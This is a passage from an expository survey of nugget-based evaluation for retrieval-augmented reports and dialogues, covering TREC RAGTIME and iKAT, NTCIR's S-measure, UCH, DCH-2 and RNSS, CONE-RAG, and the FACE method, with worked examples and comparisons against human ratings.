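Replacing the human key with DoGMaTiQ's lowers agreement by 0.07 on RAGTIME and 0.04 on NeuCLIR. Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement occurs even with the human key, so the automatic matching is the larger problem. These comparisons cover only nugget recall, since Li and colleagues left out the separate score for sentence support.

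A similar ranking doesn't require similar nuggets. For a report on the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired ten human-written questions with the closest ones from DoGMaTiQ and found that only two pairs clearly matched. Both sets included a question about where the meteorite fell. But the closest DoGMaTiQ question to the human-written one about the meteorite's weight was about how many dust particles scientists had extracted from it.

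The choice of language model also mattered. When Llama wrote DoGMaTiQ's nuggets instead of the usual Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tau with the ranking from human-written nuggets fell from 0.73 to 0.32. Li and colleagues suspect circularity, because ten of the runs came from a system that built its reports around nuggets it had written with Llama. The Llama-written nuggets in the key inflated those runs' scores. Against the fully human ranking, though, both versions had a tau of 0.51, and Claude did better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Circularity may therefore explain only part of the drop.

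### What the extra checks cost

An assessor can match nuggets by reading only the report and the key, but must also read the cited documents to check support. For this reason, Mayfield and colleagues expected assessors to spend the most time on sentences outside the key. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. RAGTIME needed assessors who could read each of the four languages, and its organizers considered human scoring of the long reports too expensive.

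A strict support rule can also hide what a system did right. If a sentence conveys three nuggets and its source backs only two, RAGTIME labels the sentence partly supported and gives no credit for any of them. Low coverage can therefore mean that a system missed the information or that it found it but cited it badly. These problems need different fixes, so plain recall is still worth reporting next to the stricter score.

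Language models make the checks cheaper but make their own errors. Most earlier work on citation support relied on such judges, although *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) notes that nobody knew whether they could replace people. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported facts, and it scored its own biographies at 65%, compared with 58% from human judges. A method based on Llama came within half a point of the human score on those biographies but scored Perplexity AI's about ten points too low. Results can also change between versions of a tool. Li and colleagues repeated Walden and colleagues' NeuCLIR test and got a tau of 0.63 instead of 0.73. They attributed the drop to randomness in the model and stricter revisions of Auto-ARGUE.

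System builders can also run an evaluation's automatic check on their own output before submitting it. Dietz, Li and colleagues report in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that most of their RAGTIME runs filtered out any citation that failed the same check Auto-ARGUE uses, and they suggest that this may expose a vulnerability in the evaluation. In the official results, Auto-ARGUE's support score was 0.95 for one of these runs and 0.83 for a similar run without the filter, while the largely human scores were 0.54 and 0.49. The filter probably improved the citations, but less than half as much as the automatic scores indicated.

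## Task-oriented dialogue: the turn as the unit

TREC's formula, the Pyramid score and ARGUE all ignore where a nugget appears in a text, so an answer gets the same recall whether it opens with the key fact or puts it after three sentences of background. In 2011, NTCIR, a Japanese series of shared tests similar to TREC, ran a task called 1CLICK that took position into account. Systems answered a search with one short text instead of a list of links, so that users could get the information quickly, without a second click. Researchers later applied the scoring method to conversations between customers and helpdesks.

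### Early information earns more

NTCIR defined a nugget for this task as "an atomic piece of factual information". Each nugget on the answer key has a weight, based on the votes of five assessors, and a vital string, which approximates the shortest text that could convey the nugget. Sakai and Kato's *One Click One Revisited* gives the example of the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka's date of birth, whose vital string is "1928.11.03".

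The official score, called S-measure, reduces a nugget's value the later it appears:

S = sum of weight × (L − position) over the nuggets in the text ÷ the same sum for an ideal text

A nugget's position is the number of characters the user has read by the end of it. L represents the user's patience, and a nugget that ends after L characters gets no credit. NTCIR set L to 500 characters, which takes about a minute to read in Japanese. The ideal text consists only of vital strings, in descending order of weight.

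Suppose the key for Tezuka has only two nuggets, "cartoonist" with a weight of 3 and the date of birth with a weight of 2. Both vital strings are ten characters long, so in the ideal text they end at positions 10 and 20, and the sum is 3 × 490 + 2 × 480 = 2,430. A text that conveys them by positions 50 and 100 gets 3 × 450 + 2 × 400 = 2,150, for a score of 0.88. If the same text starts with 200 characters of irrelevant material, the positions become 250 and 300 and the score falls to 0.47, although nugget recall is 1 in both cases.

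The result depends on how patient the imagined user is. With L at 250, about 30 seconds of reading, the text with the slow start scores zero. Sakai and Kato tried this setting on the ten runs from 1CLICK's first round. Kendall's tau with the official ranking was 0.78, so about five of the 45 pairs of runs changed order. For a query about a resort, a system that conveyed three nuggets near the beginning of its text outscored one that conveyed four, by 0.33 to 0.20 with the official setting and by 0.53 to 0.12 with L at 250.

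S-measure doesn't penalize irrelevant text after the last nugget. Two systems that listed the three duties of a Japanese citizen scored 0.98 and 0.99, although one surrounded the answer with a lot of other material. Sakai and Kato therefore added a measure of terseness, which divides the total length of the vital strings conveyed by the length of the text. The wordy answer scored 0.01 and the other 0.40. Unlike TREC's fixed length allowance, this measure accounts for how much space each nugget needs.

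Nugget size was still a problem. In the second round, the organizers extracted 3,927 relevant sentences as nuggets for 100 Japanese queries, but a sentence can contain several facts. Ekstrand-Abueg, Pavlu and colleagues describe in *Exploring Semi-Automatic Nugget Extraction for Japanese One Click Access Evaluation* how people had to break the sentences into smaller "information units". For example, "Ichiro Suzuki (born October 22, 1973) is a professional baseball player" became two units, one for the birth date and one for the profession.

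### From facts to turns

Speakers' turns already divide a conversation into units, but it can be hard to specify in advance what the conversation must cover. An evaluator of a system that gives train times can list the details every successful call must settle, such as the cities and the departure time. Zeng, Luo and colleagues point out in *Test Collections and Measures for Evaluating Customer-Helpdesk Dialogues* that this is impossible for a helpdesk, because the necessary details depend on each customer's problem.

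Zeng and colleagues therefore had annotators find the nuggets in finished dialogues, by marking the contributions that brought the customer closer to a solution. A nugget here is a step that someone took, rather than a fact that a text should convey. Recall can't be measured because there is no answer key. If a helpdesk never mentions the easiest fix, the omission doesn't count as a missing nugget. Zeng and colleagues hoped that the nuggets from one dialogue might help evaluate another about a similar problem, which would provide something like an answer key.

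In this 2017 work, a nugget was one or more consecutive posts by the same person. Using posts avoided arguments over how many facts a passage contains, but where a post ends often depends only on when someone pressed Enter. Later versions use the whole turn, meaning everything one party writes before the other replies. In *DCH-2*, Zeng and Sakai (2021) define a nugget as a turn by either party that helps the customer move from the current state toward the state in which the problem is solved. A turn is either one nugget or none, so nuggets can't overlap.

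Annotators choose from seven labels, four for customer turns and three for helpdesk turns. The last column shows each label's share of all the labels given to that party's turns in the DCH-2 corpus.

| Party | Label | Meaning | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Trigger nugget | States the problem that led to the contact | 37.0% |
| Customer | Regular nugget | Helps the helpdesk solve the problem | 36.6% |
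| Customer | Goal nugget | Confirms that the problem is solved | 4.2% |
| Customer | Not a nugget | Does not help solve the problem | 22.2% |
| Helpdesk | Regular nugget | Is useful to the customer | 59.4% |
| Helpdesk | Goal nugget | Provides a solution | 15.0% |
| Helpdesk | Not a nugget | Does not help solve the problem | 25.6% |

One dialogue in the corpus has four turns. In the first, which is the trigger, a customer complains that the app store on a Smartisan phone hasn't worked for nearly half a month and that the system won't update, though the network is fine. The helpdesk replies that the company has upgraded its encryption and tells the customer to install "System Update Service". This reply is a goal nugget because it contains the solution. The customer's next message, saying that the fix worked, is also a goal nugget. The helpdesk's closing "You are welcome" doesn't help solve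 the problem, so by the definition it isn't a nugget.

If the helpdesk had needed to ask for the phone's model first, its question and the customer's answer would both have been regular nuggets. The labels don't show which part of a turn was useful. The explanation about encryption and the instruction to install the program share one label, although only the instruction solved the problem.

### Scoring a dialogue by its useful turns

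Zeng and colleagues combined these nuggets with 1CLICK's patience setting in a measure called UCH (Utility for Customer and Helpdesk). Each nugget has a value, which shrinks the later it appears:

value counted = value × max(0, 1 − position ÷ L)

A party's goal nugget is worth 1 plus the total value of that party's other nuggets, because solving the problem matters most. UCH adds up the values for each party separately and takes a weighted average of the two sums, with equal weights by default.

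In this invented example, L is 1,000 characters, the customer's goal nugget is worth 3, the helpdesk's goal nugget is worth 2 and every other nugget is worth 1. The customer states the problem by position 50, the helpdesk asks a useful question by 100, the customer answers by 150, the helpdesk gives the solution by 250 and the customer confirms it by 300.

customer = 1 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.70 = 3.90

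helpdesk = 1 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.40

UCH = (3.90 + 2.40) ÷ 2 = 3.15

If the customer doesn't write back to confirm, UCH drops to 2.10, although the helpdesk did exactly the same work.

The formula can also give a slow helpdesk a higher score than a fast one. Suppose the helpdesk gives the solution by position 100 without asking anything, and the customer confirms it by 150. UCH is then only 1.78, because there are fewer nuggets and each goal nugget is worth less. The fast dialogue scores higher only if the imagined user is impatient. With L at 200, it scores 0.88 and the slow one 0.75.

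Zeng and colleagues tested UCH on 3,700 real dialogues from the Chinese social network Weibo. Three annotators rated each dialogue and marked its nuggets, and the researchers compared the average UCH score with the average ratings.

| What annotators rated | Kendall's tau with UCH |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the customer gave appropriate information | 0.43 |
| Whether the helpdesk gave appropriate information | 0.41 |
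| Whether the customer stated the problem clearly | 0.27 |
| Whether the problem was solved | 0.26 |
| Whether the customer was satisfied | 0.12 |

UCH agrees much more closely with ratings of how useful the messages were than with ratings of the outcome. Even the higher figures may be inflated, since the same annotators who rated a dialogue also marked its nuggets. A person who thought the helpdesk was useful would probably mark more of its posts as nuggets.

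Zeng and colleagues doubted the satisfaction ratings because the annotators were students, not the actual customers, and their opinion of the company may have influenced them. Patience also seems to matter, because UCH agreed best with satisfaction when L was about 229 characters, a quarter of the default of 916. For every rating except the helpdesk's appropriateness, UCH did best when it ignored the helpdesk's nuggets. This makes UCH awkward to use for improving an automatic helpdesk, since developers control only the helpdesk's messages.

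In a follow-up, *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Customer-Helpdesk Dialogues*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2018) compared UCH with a neural network that predicted the ratings from the dialogue's full text. The network did relatively well on satisfaction, which they attribute to its use of the wording. An annotator can see from the wording whether a customer is grateful or furious, but a nugget label records only whether the turn helped.

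### DCH-2: about twenty opinions on every turn

The same group then labeled the dialogues again with revised instructions and many more annotators. The resulting corpus, DCH-2, contains 4,390 Chinese dialogues from Weibo, and professional translators put all of them into English. The dialogues average 4.2 turns and come from 161 helpdesk accounts.

The dialogues are not a random sample of customer service. Zeng and Sakai searched for accounts with words like "assistant" or "helper" in their names and dropped those that had failed to respond in more than half of the conversations checked. They kept only dialogues with at least one turn from each party, which excluded complaints that nobody answered. For the largest batch, they also chose 700 dialogues of each length from two to six turns, plus 200 of seven turns. The corpus therefore can't show how long such conversations usually are or how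 often helpdesks reply.

Nineteen annotators labeled the first 4,090 dialogues and twenty labeled the other 300. They were Chinese students at Waseda University in Tokyo, and each labeled every dialogue in their batch. After reading the whole dialogue, an annotator rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), then labeled each turn. The annotators labeled only the Chinese text, and Zeng and Sakai assume that the labels fit the translations equally well.

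Agreement was low on everything:

| What annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- |
| Nugget type of each turn | 0.395 |
| The customer and helpdesk interacted effectively | 0.323 |
| The customer's problem was solved | 0.301 |
| The customer was satisfied at the end | 0.213 |

All four figures are far below the usual standard of 0.8. Labeling turns produced somewhat more agreement than rating whole dialogues, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. In the 2017 annotations, agreement on nuggets also depended on who wrote the post. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.49 for customers' posts and 0.17 for helpdesks' posts. Zeng and colleagues suggest that customers' posts are easier to judge because customers supply the information, while helpdesks often just ask for it.

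Many dialogues also give annotators little evidence for judging the outcome. Across 83,710 readings of dialogues in the corpus, annotators used the label for a customer's goal nugget, which marks the customer confirming a solution, only 8,079 times, or in fewer than one reading in ten. In the rest, they had to guess from other signs whether the problem was solved and the customer was satisfied. The most common answer to both questions was 0 (neither agree nor disagree), which made up 40% of the ratings for the problem and 44% of those for satisfaction.

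### Why keep the disagreement?

Sakai's *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues* proposed a task in which systems predict how the annotators' labels are distributed. This differs from the usual remedies for low agreement, which are to clarify the guidelines or keep the label with the most votes. If 12 of 20 annotators call a helpdesk turn a goal nugget, five call it a regular nugget and three say it isn't a nugget, the correct answer is the distribution (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). NTCIR adopted this approach, explaining that the judgments were highly subjective and hard to combine into a single label.

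Zeng and Sakai give the example of a customer who reports a software bug and hears that the company will fix it in the next version. Some annotators find this reply acceptable and others don't. A majority vote would label the customer either satisfied or dissatisfied and hide this disagreement. Zeng and Sakai think it is more important to have many annotators and preserve their viewpoints than to force them to agree. Researchers who prefer single labels can still take the most frequent one.

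A distribution still preserves less information than Dang and Lin's method, which scores against each person's labels separately. The evaluation compares a system's prediction for each turn only with the totals for that turn, so the score doesn't depend on whether the same people identified a solution in the second turn and a confirmation in the third.

### Scoring a prediction against a distribution

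NTCIR's main measures for nugget labels compare two distributions and give 0 when they are identical. One is the root normalized sum of squares (RNSS):

RNSS = √(sum of squared differences ÷ 2)

Suppose a system predicts (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) for the turn above, where the annotators' distribution is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The differences are 0.20, −0.15 and −0.05.

RNSS = √((0.0400 + 0.0225 + 0.0025) ÷ 2) = √0.0325 ≈ 0.18

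A system that is certain the turn is a goal nugget predicts (1, 0, 0). Goal nugget is the most popular label, but this prediction has an RNSS of 0.35. A system that gives each label a probability of one third, using no information about the turn, gets a better score of 0.24. On divided turns like this one, RNSS penalizes overconfident predictions more than uninformed ones.

RNSS treats all labels as equally different, which suits nugget types but not ratings. If every annotator rates a dialogue 2, predicting 1 for everyone is a smaller mistake than predicting −2, yet RNSS is 1 in both cases. For ratings, NTCIR therefore uses measures that take order into account, such as normalized match distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions and divides by the number of rating levels minus one. With this measure, predicting 1 gives an error of 0.25,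 while predicting −2 gives the maximum of 1.

For nuggets, NTCIR averages the errors over the customer's turns and over the helpdesk's turns, then gives the two averages equal weight.

### Nugget detection at NTCIR, 2019 to 2022

NTCIR ran the task three times. In 2019, no team's system was significantly better than the organizers' baseline, an LSTM neural network. *Overview of the NTCIR-15 Dialogue Evaluation (DialEval-1) Task*, by Zeng, Kato and colleagues, reports the 2020 results, and *Overview of the NTCIR-16 Dialogue Evaluation (DialEval-2) Task*, by Tao and Sakai, reports the 2022 results. The table gives the average RNSS on Chinese dialogues. Lower scores are better.

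| Prediction | 2020, 300 dialogues | 2022, 65 dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best team's run | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| LSTM baseline | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| Most popular label, with certainty | 0.207 | 0.290 |
| Equal probability for every label | 0.419 | 0.337 |

The third row gives the score for a system that always identifies the most popular label but predicts it with certainty. The LSTM did better than this, so it had learned something about how divided the annotators would be. No team improved on the LSTM significantly in either year, and ten of the twelve runs in 2020 and six of the seven in 2022 had a worse average. The best runs used pretrained language models such as BERT and XLNet. In 2020, such models did beat the LSTM significantly at predicting some of the quality ratings for Chinese dialogues.

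The 2022 test was too small to detect the improvement that the best team may have made. Tao and Sakai chose its size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the best and worst of ten systems, but the best run led the baseline by only 0.005. The two test sets also seem to differ. The annotators had the same instructions in both years, but they were more divided in 2022, when their label distributions were closer to equal probabilities. Nearly identical scores in the two years therefore don't show that the systems performed equally well.

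Chance may also have limited the scores, because twenty people are a small sample. If another twenty annotators with the same range of opinions labeled the turn with the distribution (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the typical RNSS between the two groups would be about 0.15 by a simple sampling calculation, not much better than the systems' averages. Chance matters less when annotators mostly agree, and they agreed more on the average turn in the 2020 test than on this one, so the systems probably still had room to improve. Later language models might do better, but small differences between good systems would be hard to measure with twenty annotators per turn.

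### Differing values or unclear instructions?

The case for keeping distributions depends on the disagreement reflecting real differences of opinion. Some of it surely does, but we can't tell from a split of 12 to 8 whether the annotators want different things from a helpdesk or read the instructions differently.

Disagreement over the promise to fix a bug in the next version could be of either kind. One annotator may think the customer should be content with the promise, while another thinks the customer deserves a fix now. But two annotators with the same opinion of the promise could also disagree about whether it counts as "a solution to the problem". One more sentence in the guidelines would settle this second disagreement without losing anyone's viewpoint.

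The researchers treated some disagreement between annotators as error, not as a difference in viewpoint worth preserving. After noticing in 2017 that annotators' feelings about a company might affect their ratings, they added a note to the form saying that satisfaction means satisfaction with the dialogue, "NOT about the customer's general satisfaction with the product/service or the company". Annotators still agreed less on satisfaction than on the other three judgments in DCH-2.

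Whether a customer was satisfied has a correct answer, and the customer knows it. NTCIR's overviews argue that there is often no "ground truth" about a helpdesk dialogue, which is more plausible for whether the two parties interacted effectively. When students disagree about a customer's satisfaction years later, the distribution of their ratings mostly reflects uncertainty about someone else's feelings. A company that wants to know whether its customers are happy would learn more by asking them.

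Even where the disagreement is about values, it reflects the values of about twenty students at one university. The distribution of their labels can show that a reply is divisive, but the proportions may not match those among Weibo's users. Adding similar annotators would make the proportions more stable but not more representative.

Two checks could help separate differences of opinion among annotators from confusion. Annotators could label some of the same dialogues again a few weeks later. If they mostly repeat their own labels while still disagreeing with one another, the differences are probably stable, though they could still come from consistent misreadings of the instructions. If they often contradict themselves, much of the spread is noise. Researchers could also collect ratings from real customers as soon as a conversation ends and compare them with the annotators' ratings. Zeng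 and colleagues listed both checks as future work in 2017. Neither the description of DCH-2 nor NTCIR's overviews for 2020 and 2022 report results from either check.

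## Conversational search and open-ended dialogue: with and without an answer key

NTCIR's annotators labeled helpdesk dialogues that had already ended. Comparing several search assistants is harder because each assistant's reply changes what the user says next. After one reply about houseplants, the user may ask how often to water them, but a different reply may lead the same user to ask whether they are safe for cats. Within a few turns the assistants are answering different questions, so no single answer key fits every conversation.

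One way to evaluate conversational systems is to write the conversation in advance, so that every system answers the same questions, and to prepare an answer key for each turn. Researchers call this reference-based scoring. In reference-free scoring, the conversation can take any direction, and a judge (usually a language model) rates the system's responses without a reference answer or a list of required facts.

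### A key for each turn of a prepared conversation

TREC used prepared conversations in its Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT), which tests assistants that adapt to the person asking. The same question may therefore need different answers (NIST, *Proceedings*, 2025). Each conversation comes with a profile of the user. *RALI@iKAT 2026* (Hui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 conversation in which the assistant has just explained double cleansing, a skincare routine, and the user asks, "Is it suitable for me?" The profile has 13 statements, including that the user drinks eight glasses of water a day and quit smoking three years ago. Annotators marked only two as relevant, one about wearing makeup regularly and one about dry skin.

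*Conversational Gold* (Abbasiantaeb, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 test and its answer keys. The test has 17 conversations and 218 turns in total. Each turn includes the user's message, a rewritten version that makes sense on its own, and a prepared response. A system answering the sixth question can read the prepared responses to the first five, regardless of how it would have answered them. An early mistake therefore can't affect later turns, and evaluators can score each turn as a separate question.

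For each of 79 turns, NIST's assessors copied useful stretches of text from relevant passages. These 2,279 stretches, about 29 per turn, are the nuggets, and they are not labeled vital or okay. They average 32 words, whereas AutoNuggetizer's limit is 12.

Because the assessors worked from many passages, they often copied the same fact more than once. For example, one nugget is "Snake plants can survive with infrequent watering" and another is that snake plants are highly drought-tolerant. A fact copied from five passages counts five times toward recall, so repetition gives it unplanned weight. Li and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning a fact did not reliably indicate its importance. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also made a shorter key by removing every nugget that another one implied, which left 1,201 nuggets. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the full and shortened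 keys was 0.848 for recall but only 0.591 for precision.

GPT-4o then extracted nuggets from the same passages and produced 6,680, nearly three times as many. Only 144 were identical to a human nugget, and almost 2,500 were new. But GPT-4o's nuggets were much shorter, averaging 14 words. The human nuggets contain about 74,000 words in total and GPT-4o's about 91,000, so the model mostly cut a similar amount of text into smaller pieces.

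### Two ways to match nuggets to a reply

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues built a scoring program, CONE-RAG, that matches nuggets in two ways.

In nugget-to-nugget matching, GPT-4o extracts nuggets from the system's reply. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, then checks whether any of them implies a nugget in the answer key. Because the reply is also split into nuggets, this method can measure precision as the share of the reply's nuggets that imply a nugget in the key.

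In nugget-to-response matching, GPT-4o reads the whole reply together with one nugget from the key and answers "yes" or "no". This gives recall only.

The two methods produce very different scores. The uva-3 run from the 2024 test has a recall of 0.138 with nugget-to-nugget matching and 0.368 with nugget-to-response matching. The length of the human nuggets can't be the main reason, because the gap is just as wide with GPT-4o's short nuggets (0.120 against 0.379). A fragment of a reply may fail to imply a nugget that the whole reply conveys, or DeBERTa may be stricter than GPT-4o. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues don't report the recall scores that would distinguish between these explanations.

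GPT-4o and DeBERTa were both tested on matching nuggets to responses. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 1,356 response-nugget pairs, and their majority answer served as the standard. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, and DeBERTa on 80.5%. Cohen's kappa was 0.61 for GPT-4o but only 0.247 for DeBERTa.

DeBERTa's accuracy looks respectable only because most pairs don't match, which makes it easy to agree by chance. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows how easy:

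chance agreement = (accuracy − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa)

Chance agreement is about 0.74 for both models. DeBERTa's accuracy of 0.805 is only 0.06 above chance, out of a possible 0.26, while GPT-4o's is 0.16 above. Chance agreement would be this high if the workers and the model each labeled about 85% of the pairs "no". In that case, a program that labeled every pair "no" would have an accuracy of 0.85, better than DeBERTa's, but its kappa would be zero and it would give every system it scored a recall of zero.

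DeBERTa's errors also affected the ranking of systems. Tau with the ranking from the workers' matches was 0.867 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for DeBERTa. With six systems, these values and the reported Spearman correlations are exactly what one and three reversed pairs would give, respectively. DeBERTa therefore probably reversed only two more pairs than GPT-4o.

To compare the human and GPT-4o nuggets, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues ranked the runs by recall with each set. Tau was 0.731, so 23 of the 171 pairs among the 19 fully automatic runs changed order. This comparison used nugget-to-nugget matching, which depended on DeBERTa. Their published recall scores for GPT-4o's nugget-to-response matching give a tau of about 0.81 for the same runs. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the matching rather than from who wrote the nuggets, although errors that GPT-4o makes with both sets could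 also bring the rankings closer together.

### High recall, low groundedness

An answer key shows what information a reply covers but not where the system found that information. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues therefore also measured groundedness, the extent to which a reply draws on the top passages the system retrieved. They calculated ROUGE-L too, which compares a reply's wording with an answer written by an assessor. The table shows five of the runs, with recall measured against the human nuggets.

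| Run | Recall, nugget-to-nugget | Recall, nugget-to-response | Groundedness | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| uva-3 | 0.138 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.191 |
| uva-4 | 0.110 | 0.395 | 0.339 | 0.197 |
| nii-1 | 0.110 | 0.364 | 0.871 | 0.202 |
| infos-2 | 0.067 | 0.149 | 0.097 | 0.237 |
| iires-1 | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.855 | 0.091 |

Runs with high recall tended to have low groundedness, with a tau of −0.25 to −0.40 depending on the key and the matching method. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues explain that a language model can supply nuggets from its own knowledge, without using the retrieved passages. ARGUE would give no credit for such nuggets without a supporting citation. A system can also be well grounded but have low recall if it repeats only a little of what it found, as iires-1 may have done. But nii-1 did well on both measures, so high recall doesn't require low groundedness.

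ROUGE-L had almost no relation to recall. Of the five runs, infos-2 was closest to the assessors' wording, but it conveyed less than half as many nuggets as the three runs above it.

The quality of a system's search results also did not reliably predict the quality of its replies. With the human nuggets, tau between the system rankings by passage retrieval and by nugget-to-nugget recall was only 0.404.

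Automatic runs had lower average nugget-to-nugget recall on turns where at least one statement in the user's profile was relevant (0.064) than on other turns (0.115). This may mean that systems handle personal questions badly, but the two groups of turns also differ in subject and difficulty.

Making the keys takes a lot of work. Lupart, Abbasiantaeb and Aliannejadi (2025) report that the organizers of the 2025 test assessed only 45 of the 188 turns. The keys also work only because the conversation is fixed. If a system asks the skincare user which products have caused problems before, the next scripted message won't answer. The test can't show whether the system would have used the answer well, or whether it can recover from its own misunderstandings. *CFDA & CLIP at TREC iKAT 2025* (2025), a paper by participants in that year's test, adds that fixed conversations don't measure speed or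 the ability to adapt to unpredictable users.

### Simulated users who follow a list of questions

For these reasons, the 2025 test added a second task in which systems talked to users simulated by a language model. TREC iKAT's overview slides rank the replies in prepared conversations by nugget recall and the interactive systems by an average score whose criteria include trustworthiness and user satisfaction. In 2026 the organizers moved the test from TREC to a workshop at the SIGIR conference. iKAT's call for participation offers teams access to the user simulator.

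The 2026 version keeps part of the answer key. According to Hui and colleagues, who took part, people wrote 92 questions about subtopics for 15 existing conversations. The simulated user asks about one subtopic at a time, and a language model scores each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it answers the current question. If the score passes a threshold, the user moves on to the next subtopic. Otherwise, the user gives feedback and rephrases the request.

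The user's wording can now depend on the system's replies, and some simulated users differ in patience or command of the language. But the subtopics are still fixed. Hui and colleagues' system averaged between 3.74 and 3.97 out of 5 for answering the subtopic questions, depending on the version. The language model rated it between 2.52 and 3.00 for sharing the lead in the conversation, such as by asking clarifying questions. They had expected this weakness because their system always answers directly. A reply that only asks a clarifying question would presumably score badly on the current subtopic, even if it were what the user needed.

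Hui and colleagues also found that better search results did not lead to better replies. The version with the lowest retrieval score, 0.557, had the highest average reply rating, 3.79, but the version with the highest retrieval score, 0.580, was rated only 0.01 lower. A language model produced all these ratings. Human evaluation was still in progress, so it isn't yet clear whether people would agree with them.

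### FACE: splitting up whatever the system said

Joko and Hasibi (2026) object that such simulations "remain constrained by predefined rubric questions". Their method, Fine-grained Aspect-based Conversation Evaluation (FACE), uses a language model to split the system's side of a finished conversation into small pieces, rate each for a particular quality and average the ratings. It uses no script or answer key.

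They credit the idea of scoring units of a conversation to Tetsuya Sakai's 2023 framework. By their account, Sakai listed twenty criteria besides factual correctness, such as modesty and conciseness, and required an evaluation method to locate the problems within a conversation. Joko's 2026 thesis, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, which includes the work on FACE, calls the framework promising but says it left open how to create and assess the units automatically.

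FACE's unit is the conversation particle, which has three parts:

- a single statement from the system, such as "How about Inception"
- its dialogue act, which is a greeting, a question about the user's preferences, a recommendation, a goodbye or something else
- the user's reaction in the next turn, such as "Inception seems interesting"

The instructions to the model call these particles "nuggets", but a particle is something the system said, whether or not it was worth saying, unlike a nugget in an answer key. Particles also differ from NTCIR's helpdesk nuggets in that several can come from one turn, and the user's messages appear only as reactions.

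Joko and Hasibi scored seven qualities, or aspects. Relevance and interestingness apply to single turns. Understanding, task completion, efficiency, interest arousal and overall impression apply to the whole dialogue. For each particle, the model samples five ratings, and FACE weights each rating by the probability the model assigned to it:

particle score = sum of (rating × probability)

In this invented example, a system recommends a film and then asks whether the user prefers recent ones. The model rates the relevance of each particle from 0 to 3. For the recommendation, it gives a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 2 with probability 0.3. For the question, it gives a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4.

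recommendation = 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.7

question = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6

turn = (2.7 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 2.15

FACE repeats this with 16 differently worded instructions and averages the results. For aspects of the whole dialogue, it averages over all the particles in the dialogue instead of those in one turn.

Every particle has the same weight, so a greeting counts as much as the recommendation the user accepts. A system can also raise its score by saying less, which makes FACE behave more like precision than recall. If the system in the example had stopped after the recommendation and its rating had stayed the same, the turn would have scored 2.7.

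Like FActScore, it has no fixed standard of completeness. The first Mill Bridge answer left out the danger of collapse, so it would create no particle for that danger. The omission might still lower the score if the user complained about it or the judging model had information about the danger. But two systems could get the same score even if one told the user half as much as the other. This matters less for film recommendations, where there are many good answers, than for advice on whether to drive a truck across the bridge.

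Neither Abbasiantaeb and colleagues nor Joko and Hasibi scored the same conversations with both nugget recall and FACE, so nobody has measured how often the two metrics would give different systems the higher score.

### How FACE writes its instructions

Because language models are sensitive to the wording of instructions, Joko and Hasibi have the model improve the instructions automatically, using human ratings of conversations between people. For each aspect, the process starts with one general instruction and runs for six rounds.

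1. A language model rates the particles using the current instructions.
2. It compares each rating with the human one and describes in words what might be wrong with the instruction.
3. It rewrites the instruction in about 50 words to address this criticism.
4. The program tries the rewritten versions on small samples and keeps the 16 most promising.
5. The four instructions whose ratings correlate best with the human ratings go into the next round.

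In the fourth step, the program has to divide its limited number of trials between instructions that have done well so far and ones it has hardly tried. It picks the instruction with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log t ÷ N)

Q is the estimated correlation with human ratings, N is the number of particles on which the program has tried the instruction, t is the number of the current trial, and c controls how much the program explores. An instruction tried on few particles gets a bonus. The six rounds leave a pool of 96 instructions, and FACE uses the 16 that do best on conversations reserved for this selection.

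The human ratings apply to whole turns or whole dialogues, not to single particles. If a dialogue has one excellent recommendation but ends badly, the process compares the rating for that recommendation with the low rating for the dialogue. This can train the model to predict the overall rating from any particle, which brings the average closer to the human ratings but doesn't guarantee that each particle's score is right.

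### The test against human ratings

To test FACE, Joko and Hasibi built CRSArena-Eval, a collection of human ratings for 467 conversations between real users and nine recommender systems. The 20,962 annotations came from 109 crowd workers, who had to pass a quiz on the definitions of the aspects. Joko and Hasibi excluded anyone who agreed with experts on less than 30% of the hidden test questions.

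The workers took about eight seconds per annotation and earned £6 per batch of 20 dialogues. At that rate, the whole collection cost about £430 before fees and rejected work. Human rating is therefore still affordable at this scale, though a developer couldn't afford to repeat it after every small change to a system.

The workers' agreement was moderate, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.436. Agreement was highest for relevance (0.612) and lowest for whether the assistant tried to interest the user in something new (0.226).

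Joko and Hasibi compared FACE with G-Eval, in which a language model writes evaluation steps and then uses them to score a reply as a whole. They also compared it with asking the model directly to rate the conversation, and with Distinct-3, which measures how varied a system's three-word sequences are. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, for all three methods that need one. The table shows how well each method's average scores for the nine systems correlated with the human averages. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, while Spearman's compares only the rankings.

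| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FACE | 0.918 | 0.838 |
| G-Eval | 0.850 | 0.833 |
| Direct request | 0.868 | 0.806 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.680 | 0.798 |

FACE is clearly ahead on Pearson's correlation, but the metrics rank the systems about equally well. Even Distinct-3, which ignores meaning, ranks them nearly as well as FACE. The nine systems differ so much in quality that it is easy to put them in roughly the right order, and Joko and Hasibi themselves advise caution with these figures.

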